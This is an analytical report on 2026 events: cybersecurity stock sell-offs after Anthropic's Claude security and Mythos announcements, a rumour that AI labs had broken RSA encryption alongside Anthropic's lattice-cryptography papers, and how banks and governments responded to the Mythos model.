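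The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the sector, fell 5.0% on 20 February, or 5.7% after subtracting the market's rise, according to the price page *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)*. On 27 March it was down 2.7% before the market opened and as much as 6.1% in early trading. The March figures are not closing prices and are not adjusted for the market's movement.

The evidence that Anthropic's news caused the fall is strongest for 20 February. The market was rising that day, and Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) reports that the launch came at 1 p.m. New York time and that selling began within minutes. This timing also suggests that Palo Alto Networks did worse than its closing figure implies. Its shares reached a high of $158.17 that day, nearly 5% above the previous close, and ended at $148.70. The high probably came before the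 launch, in which case the shares then fell about 6%.

Monday 23 February is much harder to interpret because new tariffs had pushed the whole market down, and investors were also reacting to the Citrini scenario and to Anthropic's COBOL announcement. The size of the abnormal fall on 27 March depends on the adjustment for market movements, because the market also dropped sharply during the war with Iran. If CrowdStrike normally moves twice as much as the market, its abnormal return that day shrinks to about −2.5%.

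The apparent reaction of cybersecurity shares to the Glasswing announcement in April depends on the dates chosen. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% on the day of the announcement and Palo Alto Networks rose 4.9%. Both rose again on Wednesday, after news of a ceasefire late on Tuesday, but began to fall on Thursday. From Wednesday's close to Friday's, CrowdStrike lost 11.1% and Palo Alto Networks 10.4%. Measured from the last close before the announcement, the losses were 4.9% and 3.8%. All four losses are unadjusted. Starting at Wednesday's close therefore strengthens the case that Mythos frightened investors, while ending there leaves out the losses.

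### Three explanations for the selling

If investors expected AI tools to replace the vendors' products, shares should have fallen most at companies whose main business resembles what Claude was doing. These include Tenable, which finds vulnerabilities in customers' systems, and GitLab, which sells code-checking tools to developers. Shares in Okta, which manages logins, should have fallen only slightly.

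A fear that attacks would become harder to stop leads to different predictions, and it could raise or lower security shares. Frightened customers might buy more protection. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* reports that the investment bank Stephens made roughly this point after the leak, and security shares did rise during the encryption scare of December 2026. The fear would lower the shares only if investors expected existing defences to fail. In that case, companies that block live attacks, such as CrowdStrike and its rival SentinelOne, should do worse than makers of scanners, and vendors with access to Mythos should do better than similar vendors without it. The two Mythos episodes should also lower shares more than a tool for repairing code.

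The remaining possibility is that investors sold the sector without distinguishing between firms. If so, the size of each company's fall should have little to do with its products, sector funds should show selling too, and other software shares might well fall at the same time.

Tenable's share price is the best evidence for the replacement explanation. *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (B2B News, 2026) reports that Tenable fell 12% on 23 February, the joint largest fall in the article. In ShareCompare's snapshot from 27 March, Tenable was down 8.3%, while CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were each down about 5.5%. But Netskope, which sells network and cloud security, also fell 12% in February. On the day of the launch, when investors should have been most aware of the product comparison, Webull grouped GitLab with Okta, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, all with falls of nearly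 8% or more. Okta, which manages logins, lost more than 9%, and it is hard to see why a code scanner would hurt its business that much.

Fear of harder attacks explains the falls less well. CrowdStrike had early access to Mythos and fell 7.5% on 9 April, while SentinelOne, which sells similar products and was not a listed launch partner, fell 5.4%. Tenable's extra losses in March also count against this explanation, as do the relative sizes of CrowdStrike's falls. Its market-adjusted fall on 20 February, after the mildest of the three claims, was about twice its fall after the leak and slightly larger than its fall on 9 April.

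Indiscriminate selling fits more of the figures. On 20 February investors traded about 2.8 million shares of the Global X fund, nearly five times its recent average, and someone who sells a fund is selling every company in it. On 27 March CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks closed within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. On 9 April their returns seemed to diverge, but the gap reversed the next day. The selling on 9 April also went well beyond security companies. CRN reports falls of 11.8% for Snowflake, which is chiefly a data company, and 7.9% for ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes. Both have growing security businesses, but security is hardly the main reason to own their shares. An index of software companies was down 3.1%, according to *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears*. Measured against that index instead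 of the S&P 500, Palo Alto Networks did less than one percentage point worse than expected.

The falls varied, however, even between direct competitors. On 23 February SentinelOne lost a little over 4% and CrowdStrike 9.8%. Palo Alto Networks lost only 3.1%, perhaps because its shareholders had already sold after the earnings report. Zscaler's fall on 9 April had a separate cause. Barchart's *This Analyst Just Cut Zscaler Stock to 'Neutral.' Here's Why* (2026) reports that the brokerage BTIG downgraded the shares that morning, after enquiries in the market drew subdued feedback about the next six to twelve months. Indiscriminate selling is the best of the three explanations, though investors probably marked Tenable down further, and it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

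Cybersecurity shares were also weak before the announcements. Benzinga notes that by late February a cybersecurity fund had fallen for seven weeks in a row. Shareholders who were already nervous may have needed little reason to sell.

### Do the vendors compete with a flaw-finding model?

Many analysts thought the selling made no sense. Barclays called the February fall "incongruent", according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026), and said the new tool did not compete with any company the bank covered. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said much the same of his own firm, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. After the leak, the bank Berenberg argued that the reported abilities belonged to application security (helping developers write safer code) and were not new in principle.

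CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* gives the fullest version of the objection. Managing vulnerabilities is a small part of the business of vendors such as Zscaler, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which earn most of their money by protecting laptops, networks, identities and cloud systems while people are using them. That work includes noticing that an intruder has logged in with a stolen password, which is a different job from finding a flaw in a program before release. The vendors also hold years of private data about customers and attackers, which a model trained on public data doesn't have.

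That argument is a convincing account of what the companies sold in April 2026. CRN also argues, less convincingly, that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would not have joined Project Glasswing if Mythos threatened their existence. But a company might join because it feels threatened, since staying out while its rivals get the model would only make its position worse. Participation shows that the two companies preferred having access to the model, which is compatible with either view of their future.

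Defenders of the market can reasonably reply that a share price reflects profits over many years, not only this year's product list. Suppose investors had given a 10% chance that AI would eventually halve a vendor's profits, and raised it to 25% after an announcement. Expected profits would fall from 95% to 87.5% of what they would be without AI, a drop of about 8%. That is close to CrowdStrike's loss on 20 February, and investors could have caused it without believing that a code scanner competes with CrowdStrike today. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading reasoned similarly in April, when he took the Mythos news as a sign of AI's progress against older software companies in general.

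The reply also explains why investors might reasonably mark down the whole sector if nobody knows which security jobs future models will take over. It is nearly impossible to tell from one day's prices whether investors were thinking that far ahead or giving the matter little thought, because in both cases the falls would have little to do with current products. XTB's analyst took the less charitable view, describing the April selling as an attempt to price how an unprofitable company's non-public product could disrupt a dozen markets.

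### What happened to the shares afterwards

Shares in the two largest vendors recovered quickly. CrowdStrike returned to roughly its pre-launch price by early March, about two weeks after the launch. It recovered from the leak in three trading days, and by 20 April it had passed its 8 April close. Palo Alto Networks followed a similar path, passing its own 8 April close one day later.

The table gives closing prices in dollars for the following months. Palo Alto Networks' prices for May and July come from Stoculator's *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026) and Fund Library. The autumn prices for the three companies come from Equibles' *CRWD · CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* (2026) and the same site's pages for Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Zscaler's May price is from the London market, in Twelve Data's *Zscaler Inc* (2026). The Global X fund's prices come from its price pages for April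 and July, Trendlyne's *Global X Funds* (2026) and Fund Library. CrowdStrike has split its shares since the spring, so its autumn price is the quoted price multiplied by four.

| | 8 April | 10 April | One month later | 10 July | Six to seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 426.51 | 379.02 | 527.77 (8 May) | n/a | 867.60 (6 November) |
| Palo Alto Networks | 173.78 | 155.73 | 207.88 (8 May) | 325.91 | 350.20 (early November) |
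| Zscaler | about 138 | n/a | 150.87 (13 May) | n/a | 192.47 (mid-November) |
| Global X fund | n/a | 23.30 | 27.63 (4 May) | 39.37 | 50.08 (9 October) |

Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks roughly doubled from 8 April to November, while Zscaler's gained about 40%. The fund was worth nearly twice as much in October as on 19 February, the day before the first of the three sell-offs. These gains are not adjusted for market movements, and over such a long period earnings and the overall market affect share prices far more than one announcement. CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to the end of July was 25.8% higher than a year earlier, so its customers had clearly not left it for Claude.

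The recovery counts against the simple fear that better AI models automatically make security vendors worth less, since the vendors' shares rose even as developers released stronger models throughout the summer and autumn. Investors also came to treat the companies very differently, which they had barely done on 27 March or over the two days in April. As with Nvidia, the recovery doesn't prove that the first reaction was a mistake.

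Cybersecurity shares did not fall sharply again after independent tests of Mythos Preview, which Mosk notes put it well ahead of other models at cyber tasks. If investors had sold in April because they thought the claim might be true and expected it to hurt the vendors, confirmation should have lowered the shares again. Yet from 13 April to 15 May CrowdStrike never lost more than 4.6% in a day, and it ended the period 48% higher. Perhaps most investors had believed Anthropic from the start, so they learned little from the tests. They may also have changed their minds about who would profit from a dangerous model. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the test results separately from other news, and daily closing prices can't distinguish between these explanations.

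## How a rumour about broken encryption spread in late 2026

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI developer had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet. By 5 December, cryptocurrencies had lost about $200 billion in value within a 24-hour period, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of classified systems to replace their encryption faster, and Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed finding weaknesses in encryption now in use. Neither company has said that it broke RSA.

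Much of the coverage conflated the RSA rumour, Anthropic's published papers on a newer kind of encryption, and the weaknesses that the two companies had reported privately to the US government.

### The encryption in question

Banks, websites and messaging apps use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Public-key systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem, involving points on a curve, and provides comparable security with much shorter keys.

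A large enough quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one. NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards, most of them based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method.

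### From a blog post to a government warning

Recent events made the rumour seem plausible. During the autumn AI had settled several famous problems in mathematics, and in September an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. The engineer coordinated computing capacity and did not use a new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracked the rumour, traces it to speculation in October about the mathematical results and then to anonymous posts in November.

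On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a respected computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that AI developers were holding back "one or more bombshells" about breaking codes, though he was much less sure what they were. The next day *Nature* ran a story on the rumours, which it said it could not confirm. On 27 November Aaronson narrowed his claim, saying he had specific information about a theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use, but none about the more alarming rumours.

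By then the public story was about RSA encryption. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that over the weekend of 28–29 November, Elon Musk wrote that "a few people" had told him of an AI lab cracking RSA-2048, a common version with a 2,048-bit key. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to a statement that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, had not yet published. Charles Hoskinson, one of several people who had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work backward from it to the text, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), a reader of the post used two AI models to guess the title and check it against the hash.

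On the morning of Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity office announced that it was reviewing claims about RSA-2048. Anthropic and OpenAI still had not commented, but more accurate information was starting to appear. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a US government source's remark that Anthropic's work was theoretical. That evening Anthropic published four papers on lattices, and CIRG published its assessment of them. Several of the panel's members had received the results on 16 November.

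The matter looked closed for about a day. Then, on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office also said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* announced that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's guidance.

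That night, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted on X that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the posts. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Prince suggested in another post, which he later deleted, that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048.

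On Thursday British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but said they saw no immediate threat. Late that day NIST published a short statement, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises for giving too little detail. The agency said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire its older standards earlier, but it did not name any affected algorithm or link to the statement from its home page.

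On Saturday 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) interviewed an American official, who said that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food. The next day, as Soghoian notes, Reuters reported that the NSA had already stopped the developers' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at any future findings.

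### Three matters under one headline

| | RSA rumour | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption concerned | RSA, chiefly with 2,048-bit keys | The new post-quantum standards | Some methods now in use, not named |
| Who vouches for it | Nobody with stated first-hand knowledge | Anthropic, after an outside panel's review | Anthropic and OpenAI, supported by US and British officials |
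| Computer an attacker would need | An ordinary one, according to the rumour | A very large quantum computer | Not stated |
| Public evidence | None | Papers and computer-checked proofs | Statements only |

The lattice papers are the easiest of the three to assess. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic regularity that makes the encryption more efficient. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on such lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel gives its running time, for a structure of size n with a fixed number of components, as:

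steps = n^(c × log n)

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n, and the formula leaves out some smaller factors. This kind of growth, called quasi-polynomial, is faster than any fixed power of n. But it is much slower than 2ⁿ, which is why cryptographers took the result seriously.

The attack is a threat only if c is small. Both standards use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, which a very large computing effort could manage. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which is infeasible. These values of c are only illustrations, but the panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards and on assumptions that favour the attacker. The more secure versions add components but keep n at 256, so a speed-up that appears as n grows doesn't directly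 apply to them.

CIRG called the attack "galactic", meaning that it requires far too much computation to run, and concluded that it falls far short of compromising the NIST standards. Anthropic reported no new way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. NIST reached the same view of its standards. Aaronson was more pessimistic about the long run, because researchers often reduce the constants that make such attacks impractical, and he had questioned years earlier why NIST chose structured lattices at all. The panel also expects better attacks, but considers it unclear whether they will make the standards easier to break.

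The panel advised continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. A reader who had seen only that AI had found an attack on post-quantum encryption might well have stopped the move.

### What outsiders can infer about the secret weaknesses

In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

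Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, tried to work out the details from the NSA's guidance. The agency had told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, but suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve as a stopgap. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. He also reasoned that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a leap in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned such a leap.

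Matishak and Martin report that none of the methods on the removal list had been approved for US national security systems. The NSA may have listed them for that reason alone, which weakens the argument. The security writer Bruce Schneier separately reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attack that needs a thousandth of the expected effort can count as a break even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

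### Which parts were a false alarm

As of early December, the fear that the internet was about to fail was a false alarm, and so was the fear that Anthropic's papers had undone the new standards. The claim about RSA is better described as unsupported than false. Nobody has published a fast factoring method or shown a full-size key being broken, and the NSA would hardly suggest 3,072-bit RSA, even as a stopgap, if it knew that RSA was broken. But the companies did not rule out a break in RSA on 5 December.

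The rumour's central claim, that AI developers were withholding a discovery that mattered for encryption in use, was true. On 25 November Aaronson had written that new algorithms would break systems in use. On 27 November he retreated to the theoretical result, because that was all he had specific information about. His evidence justified this caution, but it took him further from what the companies confirmed eight days later.

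America 2.0 had a similar problem because its tracker's question was too narrow to cover the part of the story that held up. On 28 November it correctly rated the evidence for an RSA break as low and listed the events that would change the rating, including a developer confirming a result that threatened RSA and an agency changing its RSA guidance because of a new attack. Something close to both happened within a week, but the encryption involved was not named.

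The evidence for the undisclosed weaknesses remains at the second of the four grades, a developer's bare statement. The claim is more credible because two rivals have made it and American and British officials support it, though the public record doesn't show whether those officials reproduced the findings or were only told of them. The companies have also committed to expensive work by moving the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for organisations' most important systems.

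The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If so, a weakness found in 2026 could cause harm years afterwards, so the lack of visible harm in December is poor evidence that the rumour was false.

### Cryptocurrencies fell and security shares rose

The $200 billion figure comes from a *Guardian* report of 3 December, which Sabin cites. Cryptocurrencies predictably suffered most. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns which coins, so anyone who could calculate private keys from public ones could spend other people's money, and no bank could reverse the payment. Some holders seem to have taken the warning seriously. CoinDesk, which Tsai quotes, reported that four wallets inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address on Thursday, hours after the American warning.

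Bitcoin was already in a long decline, however. It had fallen more than 40% since 4 September, its second-worst three-month fall in five years. Sabin blames the encryption panic, but the rumour didn't start until October or reach a wide audience until the last week of November, so at least some of the fall must have had other causes. The loss in the worst 24 hours was surely larger than the three-month average of a little under 0.6% a day, but the weak market probably added to it.

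Shares in security companies "soared" over the same days, according to Caputo and colleagues, who give no figures. In April, such shares had fallen after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A plausible reason is that investors in April could imagine customers replacing a security product with Claude, whereas in December the government was telling customers to upgrade.

The NSA's call, the agencies' reassurance, the eight companies' statement and Prince's posts all came within hours of one another on 2 December, so an event study could not show which piece of news moved prices.

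### How secrecy made the rumour grow

The companies had a good reason to withhold the details of weaknesses in encryption that people still use. Their silence about the lattice papers is harder to justify, because publishing them endangered nobody. Aaronson wrote that he did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released them once the rumours started. The outside panel needed some time with the results, which may explain part of the two weeks. Anthropic may also have been unable to deny the rumours honestly. If it already knew of weaknesses in current encryption, it could not call the rumours baseless, and a denial limited to RSA would have pointed readers toward other methods. This is conjecture, because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries.

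People who knew part of the story then revealed that there was a secret. Aaronson answered his readers' questions on the principle that he would not lie to them. Weis posted a link to an empty page, and Hoskinson posted a code that he presumably expected nobody to crack. Prince said outright that he could not give details. Each hint made the secret seem more important without helping anyone judge how dangerous it was. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

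Aaronson had written about breaking codes in general, but outsiders assumed the most familiar possibility, and within days the story was about factoring and RSA, the best-known code. Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Aaronson, Musk and Schneier each relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have heard the same claim from the same briefing. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't trace the origin of the worst rumours.

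Then officials had to respond, and readers took the response as confirmation. The German office had said only that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claims. The headline of Tangermann's article described this as a warning that RSA may have been cracked.

A small calculation shows how little the German announcement should have changed anyone's mind. Suppose a reader gives the RSA claim a 5% chance of being true. The office would almost certainly review a true claim, say with a probability of 95%. With journalists calling, it would very likely review a false one too, say with a probability of 80%. The chance that the claim is true, given the review, is:

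(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 5.9%

The NSA's announcement was much stronger evidence, because the agency would be unlikely to report discoveries that did not exist. But it was evidence that AI companies had found some weakness, not evidence for the claim about RSA. The announcement also came two days after Anthropic's papers, which made it easy to connect with the wrong discovery. Matishak and Martin wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the warning referred to those papers. Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, a comparison of news coverage, groups the NSA's call and Anthropic's lattice result under one story, as though the result had led to the call.

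Sabin describes a cycle in which rumours spread, well-known people amplify them, and officials calm everyone down days later. On 2 December, however, the reassurance came first and did not work. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that afternoon that officials saw no immediate threat, and Prince posted that night.

One reason may be that "accelerate immediately" and "no immediate threat" sound contradictory. The two are consistent because large organisations need years to replace their encryption and so have to start long before an attack is possible. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, made this point when he called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. The NSA also had an ordinary reason to press the issue, because a deadline for national security systems was coming on 1 January, as Otto notes. But in Paoletto's *Tech Giants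 Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", which gave people a reason to look for a hidden reason behind it.

### The PHP scare and the November outages

Two earlier episodes that autumn were similar in some ways. In October the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, led to predictions that much of the internet would go dark. The flaws were real, but Sabin reports that they proved much harder to exploit than the early warnings had suggested. The term "false alarm" fits this episode better than the encryption scare, because outsiders could establish within weeks that the danger was much smaller than people had said. They can't yet do that for the undisclosed encryption weaknesses.

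The Associated Press reported that outages between 11 and 17 November hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and that a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Companies could not immediately explain the failures, and foreign bots spread conspiracy theories in the meantime. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

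AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, ties the outages to repairs of one such flaw, in the programming language Java. But he puts the flaw's discovery less than two weeks before 30 November. The outages began several days before the discovery, so repairs to that flaw could explain at most the last of them.

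The outages probably made the encryption rumour easier to believe. By late November many people had just seen banks and flights stop without a clear explanation, and the PHP warnings were only a month old. Sabin worries that such events will eventually have the opposite effect, and that people will ignore a warning that deserves attention.

### How the press covers AI claims

Several news reports on the rumour had headlines that suggested much more than the articles claimed. *Nature* asked in its headline whether AI had "cracked Internet encryption" and mentioned stunned scientists, but in the article the journal could not confirm the rumours. On 28 November the *Guardian* ran a headline about AI labs withholding revelations "that could cause global chaos", but reported in the article that no AI company had made a concrete announcement about encryption.

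Research found that earlier AI coverage relied heavily on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI stories in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates modern chatbots, so the proportions may have changed. Coverage of the encryption rumour also differed from this pattern, because the companies said nothing for most of the first week and journalists had to rely on a blogger, social media and anonymous sources.

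Nobody appears to have measured whether corrections of AI danger claims get as much attention as the claims. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Estelle Dumas-Mallet and colleagues, 2017) followed up 156 findings that newspapers had covered. Later reviews confirmed slightly fewer than half, and newspapers rarely reported the later studies that found no effect. Corrections of AI claims might get more coverage, because it is still news when an alarming story is disproved within a week.

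The encryption scare produced prominent corrections that were fair on the public evidence of the day but soon became outdated. Martin's story of 1 December accurately explained that the lattice papers threatened no current system. The NSA made its announcement the next day. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in some of it.

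## How governments and regulators act before the evidence is in

American officials warned the country's largest banks about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it and before any independent party had published a test of it. Central banks, ministries and agencies took further steps over the next six months. Most of the lasting steps came after the first independent test, and several had other causes, so the episode is a weaker example of governments regulating on a company's word than the first-day warning suggests.

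### The first weeks

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank chief executives to a meeting at the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to be sure that the banks knew about the risk from Anthropic's new AI and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank probably needed the warning least because it was already a partner in Project Glasswing. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about risk to the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

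The meeting was easy to arrange. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the bankers were already in town that day. Canada's finance ministry, its central bank and bank executives met on the Friday.

The Bank of England put Anthropic's Mythos model on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where regulators and financial firms prepare for disruption (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). On 14 April the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). He also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities,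 and Anthropic agreed (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) responded more calmly. Its supervisors planned to raise the model in their regular conversations with banks and had not scheduled a special meeting with top managers, according to Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026).

The British group and the ECB then reached opposite conclusions about how well prepared their banks were. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April the British group announced that the industry was "prepared". CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reports that in late May the ECB's outgoing vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said euro-area banks were broadly not ready. The British group's verdict deserves less weight because the group included the firms whose readiness was at issue,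 whereas the ECB had spent weeks questioning banks.

Lack of access made either judgment hard to check. Bailey said on 29 May that British banks still could not run Mythos on their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Euro area banks had been in the same position earlier that month. Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Frank Elderson of the ECB told them that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction".

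### What officials had heard in private

Senior American officials knew about Mythos well before the announcement. On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling them the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune (2026) dates the warnings to at least a month before 10 April. About a week before the launch, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to attacks, according to CNBC, as cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The executives included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

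These briefings gave officials more time than the public had, but not necessarily better evidence. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefed NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American utilities and other essential services. Yet two weeks after the launch, CISA still couldn't use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

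The NSA was better placed to judge Mythos. Axios reported on 19 April that the agency was using the model, even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA had the model before Bessent and Powell met the bankers. Three days after that meeting, Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests the government was still working out what the model could do.

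Britain's AI Security Institute published what seems to have been the first independent test around 13 April, roughly a week after the announcement. The test found a real advance in hacking ability, with limits. The American and Canadian meetings with banks came before that test. British officials may have known the results sooner, because the institute had early access to the model.

### From April to the White House Accord

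The main American measure was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) never mentions Mythos, but outside accounts link the order to the model. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the order to Mythos in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the model led the administration to speed up work it had already begun.

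Much of the order extended existing practice. The Commerce Department was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces that testing to the Biden administration and notes that it covered biological and chemical risks as well as cybersecurity.

Trump did add some new measures. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of essential services to coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and told the NSA's director to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

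The administration had considered going much further. According to CSIS, Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access, and Trump cancelled its signing in May. David Sacks, an informal adviser and former White House AI chief, had pressed for the shorter period and a voluntary scheme, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A clause in the final order rules out using it to create mandatory licences. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. A software maker can fix a reported flaw, but it is much less clear what an agency can fix when given a whole model.

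Despite that clause, the government blocked a release by other means. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June.

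The German broadcaster DW reports that the government acted after identifying potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse, so it had some reason to act beyond Anthropic's April announcement. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

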